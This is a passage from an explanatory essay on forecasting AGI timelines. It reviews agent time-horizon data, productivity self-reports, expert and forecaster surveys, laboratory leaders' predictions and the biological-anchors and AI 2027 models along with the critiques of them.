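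Real requests also fail for reasons that benchmark designers try to remove, such as unclear or impossible instructions and broken tools. If 15% of requests failed for these reasons, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and he says the uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

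Choosing an 80% success rate has an even larger effect, because OpenAI's data look very different at 50%. The table below applies METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
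| 50% time horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value at 80% matches Naam's 16 minutes, partly by luck, since his figure includes the adjustment. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months several groups estimate from benchmarks. At 80%, the horizon hardly changed. Naam claims that real work is improving much more slowly than the trend lines predict. That therefore seems right for dependable work but wrong for work that succeeds half the time. The gap in level is also smaller at 50%, where METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview is about seven times the October value.

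The exact minutes are not very reliable, because they come from a curve through only two points and the 80% values lie far below two hours, where the data begin. But the pattern makes sense if the kind of work matters as much as its length. Agents will then fail at some short tasks while completing some long ones, and better models can raise the success rate on long tasks considerably without making short ones dependable.

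OpenAI's success rates rely on an AI classifier's judgment of whether each task succeeded, and the September analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The rates understate the models' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

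Human steering makes the comparison even harder. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task has not worked independently, but it may have saved its user most of a day. So although autonomous success rates are a good measure of how close AI is to replacing a researcher, they are a poor measure of how much it helps a researcher who supervises it.

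### How unreliable agents could speed up research

Research can speed up considerably even if agents can't do long tasks alone. The effect depends on how much of the work AI makes faster and by how much:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that work becomes. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI makes 41% of the work 12 times as fast and has no effect on the rest, the whole process becomes about 1.6 times as fast, which matches the rough estimate derived from METR's 80%. Employees could therefore be 12 times as fast at some tasks while the company as a whole speeds up much less.

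By the same formula, if 59% of the work doesn't get any faster, the overall pace of research can never exceed about 1.7 times the old pace, even if AI does everything else instantly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Further acceleration would then depend on AI getting better at things it does badly now, such as planning experiments and judging whether a result is sound.

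This limits what METR's finding implies about AGI. A 1.6-fold gain from AI is more likely if AGI is within ten years than if it is much further off, but very good programming tools could produce that gain in either case. The acceleration also isn't fully independent evidence from the rising benchmark scores, because Anthropic builds its index from those scores. Research led mostly by AI, with people contributing few of the important ideas, would be much stronger evidence that AGI is close.

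### What staff say and what experiments find

METR regarded the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey. It found that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing gave it little value as evidence about risk, and that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

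The best-known demonstration of that difficulty is METR's 2025 randomised trial. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most developers used Cursor Pro, an AI coding program, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed that it had cut the time by 20%. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said that the study could not yet explain this gap.

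Much stronger models have replaced the ones the trial tested, so it is now mainly useful as evidence about self-reports. The developers underestimated their working time with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce a reported twelvefold gain only to eightfold, so the trial doesn't show that all large self-reported gains are imaginary. Eightfold is still far more than Anthropic's overall acceleration. Most of the gap between that acceleration and the reported gain would have to come from something else, such as work that AI doesn't speed up, or extra tasks that employees would never have attempted without it.

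Repeating the trial has become difficult. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't join the group that works without it. METR believes that AI is making programmers more productive, but says it can no longer measure the effect reliably with this design. If the people who gain most refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks for which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the effect. Bowley doubts that anyone can design a practical controlled experiment now that everybody uses AI. A company could still run a more limited one by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams a month before the rest. That would measure how much the new model improves on the old one, which is more relevant to whether research is accelerating.

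OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. Such questions make people consider what they would lose, and the answers allow a rough calculation. If 1% more staff and 1% more computing together raise a team's output by 1%, and each has a constant percentage effect, the two answers are consistent only if agents raise output by about 23%. This is a much smaller gain than a twelvefold one, and closer to what a team, rather than one enthusiastic user, might experience. The estimate still rests on opinions, and it would change under a different assumption about staff and computing.

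## Surveys, forecasting panels and laboratory leaders: the dates people give and their record

The developers in METR's trial misjudged how long they had spent on work they had just finished. Predicting when AGI will arrive is much harder, yet thousands of researchers, forecasters and company leaders have given dates, some decades apart.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Dates fifty years apart were common. Most often, the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as in 34 of the 95.

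Predicting that AGI is about twenty years away is convenient for the predictor, because the date is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough off that nobody can prove them wrong for most of a career. If people make this same prediction in 1965, 1985 and 2005, we learn nothing from it about when AGI will arrive, because they would have made it whether AGI was near or far.

The paper became well known for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one of its categories was "expert authority". Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore counted as experts in some rows and non-experts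 in others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by group:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People who worked on AGI gave the earliest dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names two likely biases towards early dates. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database counts that whole survey as one prediction, just as it counts a single enthusiast's forecast.

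Armstrong and Sotala also gave a theoretical reason to distrust the dates, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and people who predict AGI have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala added that the kind of work remaining matters. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a project will take if it needs only money and effort, but hardly anyone can say when a missing idea will turn up, so mathematicians seldom predict the year someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A date for AGI therefore deserves more trust if the forecaster can show that no new idea is needed.

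### The 2022 tournament and the Brier score

A better test of forecasters is to ask many people the same precise questions and check their predictions once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute set up such a test in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, took part. They spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another, and made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

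Superforecasters and experts were asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

The Brier score measures how bad such a forecast was:

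Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The superforecasters' score on this question is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The rule gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, but 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying zero.

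One miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a true probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen. But the tournament had three more questions about AI test scores, and both groups underestimated the results on all three. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If we treat all four questions as yes-or-no events, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. However, the four misses aren't independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

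These forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast but didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which suit such rules, so the results only moderately support trusting a trend line over a forecaster.

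Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the two groups will score 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, their scores will hardly differ, at 0.0001 and 0.0081.

So far, accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose date for AGI to believe. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but chance could explain the difference. People can evidently agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what such scores lead to.

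### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without disruption, so their dates leave out delays from wars or bans. The table gives the year in which their combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, both for this question and for a related one about when machines could take over every occupation. The figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

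| Year of survey | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The distance has shrunk from 45 years to 18, so these researchers aren't just repeating the same number of years, as many earlier predictors seemed to. An older survey makes the change look smaller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, based on answers collected a few years earlier. Its definition was easier to meet, since machines only had to carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person.

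AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before GPT-5 was released. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The 10% response rate is low, though in the 2023 survey most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading laboratories are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less at these venues.

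The wording of the question affects the dates more than almost anything that happened in AI between the surveys. In the 2024 survey, the date for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people was 56 years later than the date for their doing every task. It should be no later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. "Every occupation" may make people think of a particular job, such as surgeon or priest, while "every task" remains abstract.

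Forecasts also differ, more subtly, depending on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some researchers gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance for each of a set of fixed years. The fixed-year version tends to produce later dates, even though both versions are logically about the same beliefs.

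Combining the answers also takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve through the few points each person gives, then merge the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of success by 2042 at 95%, 40% and 15%. An analyst who averages these probabilities gets 50%, and so reports 2042 as the year by which success has a 50% chance. An analyst who uses the middle answer reports a later year, because the middle answer for 2042 is only 40%.

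AI Impacts kept its survey questions nearly identical, so the surveys can show that researchers as a group have moved their predicted dates earlier. The predicted year is much less certain, because a different but equally sensible question could have moved it by half a century.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public, with monthly surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. It defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster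 by 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The figure applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century:

P(AGI by 2050) = 80% × 50% = 40%

That leaves 40% for the second half of the century and 20% for later or never. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), which must be after 2050. This is a rough calculation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

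The panel members were also forecasting their own panel's judgment, since the 80% is the chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Some test like this is necessary because no official body will certify AGI, but the results are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and corrected it after criticism, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share of the panel is different from a probability, because someone who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" sees no chance of a majority choosing it.

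The same survey asked what the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Both figures imply a doubling time of about seven months, the rate for 2019 to 2025, whereas several groups estimated four months for the recent past. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about four hours, so both forecasts were again too low. The two groups differ less than they did in 2022, and superforecasters now give the earlier dates. They expect an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts expect it in 2030 and the public in 2037.

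Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, expect AGI much earlier than the expert panel does. In July 2026 their median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The definitions explain part of the difference. For the weaker version, a single system must pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human), do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger version includes a harder Turing test, high scores in many subjects and on programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model car. A system could meet either definition without being able to do most office jobs, and a system that did office work very well but had no robot body would fail the stronger one.

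Metaculus dates have sometimes moved later while test scores rose. At the end of 2024 the median for the stronger version was about 2031. By July 2026 it had moved later by a year or more, even though the best models had improved greatly. The date can move later without any bad news. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance reaches 50% after about six and a half years. After another year without AGI, that point is still six and a half years away, so the date has moved back by a year. The Metaculus median was about six years away on both occasions. Forecasters may also have learned which items on the list will take longest, and higher mathematics scores don't help meet the robotics requirement.

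### What laboratory leaders have said

Laboratory leaders give earlier dates than any of the expert surveys. In autumn 2024 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of AGI in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he thought it was "probably three to five years away". The same month Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "powerful capabilities" in two to three years. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". Brockman expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning an AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though unevenly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, he hinted that it might open the age of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg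 article.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, has said that AGI already exists, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, which implies that AGI does not yet exist by most definitions.

None of the periods in which laboratory leaders predicted AGI would arrive has ended, but some of their smaller predictions can now be checked. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the software industry as a whole but much closer for his own company, Anthropic, where he later said it had come true. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A leader can apparently judge progress at their own company correctly and still expect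 it to happen elsewhere sooner than it does.

The leaders may give early dates because they know something the public doesn't. They see new models months before release, and Altman's tone changed around the time OpenAI announced o3, a model with far better reasoning scores than any before it. Their advantage may also be growing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that 17 expected companies and governments to keep the systems that are best at AI research increasingly to themselves. In a stricter count of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. The usual reasons for keeping them internal were that a release helps competitors and that the computing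 power is more valuable for the laboratory's own research.

The other reading is that laboratory leaders predict AGI soon because it helps them raise money. A laboratory that needs tens of billions of dollars has a financial reason to say that AGI is close, even if it is forty years away. If we assume that a chief executive would say so with a probability of 90% when AGI is near and 60% when it is far off, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the statement would be weak evidence that AGI is near. Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than laboratory researchers. That finding is consistent with both readings, but it could also arise because people who already believe in AGI apply for jobs at the laboratories.

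METR's investigation at Anthropic found that capabilities there had been improving about twice as fast as before. This makes it less likely that talk of rapid internal progress is only salesmanship, at least at that company. But an executive can be right about the pace of progress and still not know how far away AGI is. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests are also better evidence of sincerity. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and an Anthropic researcher resigned the same month with a warning about the risks. Commercial interest explains these actions less well than it explains an optimistic forecast, though sincere people can also be wrong about dates.

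### What the sceptics say

Doubts about near-term AGI are common among researchers who don't run companies. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a judgement about a method and doesn't include a date. The term "current approaches" is also unclear. If reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning count as a new approach, respondents could be right about scaling and AGI could still arrive soon.

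A smaller, more recent poll asked both how AGI would be reached and when. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. AGI already exists according to 22.3% of the researchers, while 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% chose one of the three early answers, at least 18% must have chosen one of them and also said that a breakthrough was needed. They either expect the breakthrough soon or did not consider the questions carefully. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by about eight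 points.

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail when a problem differs from their training data. In an October 2025 lecture described by Buntz, he said that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip), and that they had begun to fade. His examples were Meta's Llama 4 and GPT-5. He also pointed out that Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a favourite of people who believe in scaling, had come to agree with him about the limits of language models.

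The claim about pace has not held up well. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 16 points in the year after GPT-5, roughly as fast as before. Marcus's point about unreliability has held up better. According to one calculation from OpenAI's records, the length of task that its agents complete 80% of the time hardly changed between March and October 2026. In September, Marcus denied that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported.

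Yann LeCun objects that language models lack a model of the physical world. He told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he made a specific claim that is easier to check. He said no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered the question correctly about a year later. This counts against his view of what text can teach, but one easy question doesn't refute his wider claim about planning. He is also less sceptical about dates than people often assume, since by early 2025 he expected AGI within "several years", though by other methods.

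Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant an AI that could do an employee's job, and he thought today's agents still lacked several abilities this would require, such as continuing to learn on the job. His experience with self-driving cars had made him wary of impressive demonstrations. His date of about 2035 is seven years earlier than the AI Impacts date and at least fifteen years earlier than the expert panel's. Many people took the interview as a reason to lower their expectations, though his forecast is sceptical only in comparison with forecasts of AGI in two or three years.

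### What these dates add

Most people who give dates are summarising evidence that everyone else has also seen, so readers can easily count it twice. Suppose a reader and an expert both start at even odds that AGI is near, and a new test result with a likelihood ratio of two moves each of them to two to one. If the reader hears the expert's odds and doubles their own again, they reach four to one from a single test result.

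An expert's date adds information if the expert has seen evidence the reader hasn't or is better at weighing it. Laboratory leaders and their staff may have such evidence, but they also have the strongest reasons to give early dates. Superforecasters are good at weighing evidence on many subjects, yet their AI forecasts in 2022 were worse than those of experts, and they had to catch up. No group combines good access to evidence, a proven record on this question and no stake in the answer.

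Surveyed experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated test scores a few months to three years ahead, so it makes sense to expect faster progress on tests than their median forecasts suggest. This doesn't mean AGI will come proportionally sooner than they say, because their dates also depend on how much work remains beyond the tests, and nobody has scored them on that. Their answers also vary with the wording of the question. Sensible versions of one question give 2042 and 2098, so a wide range summarizes what researchers believe better than a single year.

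Forecasters' disagreements are more informative than their average dates. An executive who says 2028 and a professor who says 2060 may well expect similar models next year. They differ over whether AGI requires a new idea, whether reliability will improve along with test scores, and whether AGI has to handle every job or only most work at a computer.

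## How forecasting models set a date for AGI and how to test them

A forecasting model for AGI starts with a quantity that has been growing, such as the computing power used in training. The modeler assumes a rate of future growth and a level at which AGI (or a milestone on the way to it) arrives, then calculates the date. Because the assumptions are written down, critics can change one and see how much the date moves, which they can't do when an expert only names a year.

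### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the landmark model of the early 2020s to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck, which replaces a much vaguer question with one about a measurable quantity.

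The anchors are estimates from biology. A human brain might perform about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 by the age of 30, which is the lowest anchor. The highest is the total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which might be about 10^41. The anchors in between depend partly on how long a model must act before it learns whether it did well, which could be moments or years. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

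The date is the first year in which the left side of this formula reaches the right:

budget × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms = operations needed with 2020 algorithms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI needs 100 million times as much computation as the largest training run of 2020, and that bigger budgets and cheaper chips together double the available computation every year. If algorithms also become 30% more efficient each year, effective computation (available computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 2.6-fold a year and reaches the requirement in about 19 years, in 2039. If algorithms become 200% more efficient each year, it grows sixfold a year and reaches the requirement in about ten years, in 2030.

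Cotra's forecast went wrong in much this way. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while the essay puts the real figure at 200%. Compounded over ten years, the two rates give improvements that differ by a factor of more than 4,000. She had warned readers that she had thought less about this component than about the model's other three main ones.

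*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Her reasons included a lower bar for transformative AI, the possibility of training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* points out that none of her roughly five changes was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She moved the date in what now looks like the right direction, but did not directly correct her estimate of that rate, which was the estimate furthest off.

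Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the model but still valued it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that the model could rule out extreme views even if it couldn't pick a year. The invented growth rates above show how wide the bounds are. Getting from 10^24 operations to 10^41 takes 41 years at the slower rate and 22 at the faster one.

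### From task length to an automated coder

Later models rely less on biology and more on what AI systems have done. The best known is behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median later moved to 2028, partly because of the model.

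The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, an AI that can do the job of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. It starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which it sets at 15 minutes in early 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model gives about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

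months needed = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

Here n is the number of doublings. With a 2,000-hour working year, the two curves give these results:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The forecasters disagreed about the endpoint by a factor of 80. That disagreement shifts the date by more than two years on the steady curve but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve. Switching from the steady curve to the accelerating one brings Lifland's date forward by three years. The model then adds some months for the AI to become cheap enough. Finally, it counts each calendar day as more than one day of progress as AI automates and speeds up research, which brings the dates in both columns forward.

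### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after examining the model's code in detail. titotal (2025) objected most strongly to the accelerating curve, because it always reaches infinity after the same length of time. Even if a forecaster started with a horizon of a nanosecond and required one of a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The report on the model gave few arguments for this curve, and one of them, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, if anything supported slower growth.

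The model also fitted the past poorly. When titotal added the feedback from automated research, the median accelerating curve did not match METR's data at all. The "exponential" curve, which the feedback also bends upwards, matched only loosely. Running the feedback equation backwards implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% in that period.

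Even a curve that fits the existing data well leaves the forecast date uncertain. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points and found almost no difference in how well they matched. Yet by 2030 one curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data to ignore. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

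Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared was not representative of the model, dropped the argument about release delays, and accepted that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They wrote that the probability in the model is still more than 10% if growth does not accelerate on its own. They also defended the idea behind the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that the curve would eventually take AI from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could improve so much in that time.

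Other readers defended the forecasting exercise but not its accelerating curve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too strict a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* is by a blogger who had also distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero, but who thinks people can make good use of a flawed model.

titotal was right about the main point, which is that the form of the curve produced much of the result and the data could not justify it. Lifland's answer, that nobody can forecast AGI from simple extrapolation alone, is also fair. It does mean that the model's output is closer to organised opinion than to measurement, and Lifland himself accepted that its many freely chosen parameters are a reason to distrust it. His revised model of 2025 gave medians of 2029 and 2030.

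### Grades and revisions

Because *AI 2027* made dozens of concrete predictions, people can check it before 2027 is over. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data made the overall figure "more like 75%".

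These percentages depend on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, but a plain average over individual predictions gave 75%, so the choice of method changed the grade as much as the new data did. The time horizon was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 66% of the pace of the mistaken graph. The forecasters also graded themselves, though few people who forecast AGI publish enough to be graded.

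The group has since replaced the 2025 model and its milestone. The new milestone is an "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he cut the required time horizon from three years to one. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, so roughly a third of the change came from his revised view of what an automated coder requires.

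In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work because of AI. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

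Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Doubling the required uplift to 40 adds only five months, but the present uplift matters far more. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, would push the date to 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

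All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently". But the same three people chose the parameters for each method, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore some evidence that the forecasts are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are right.

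### The November forecast

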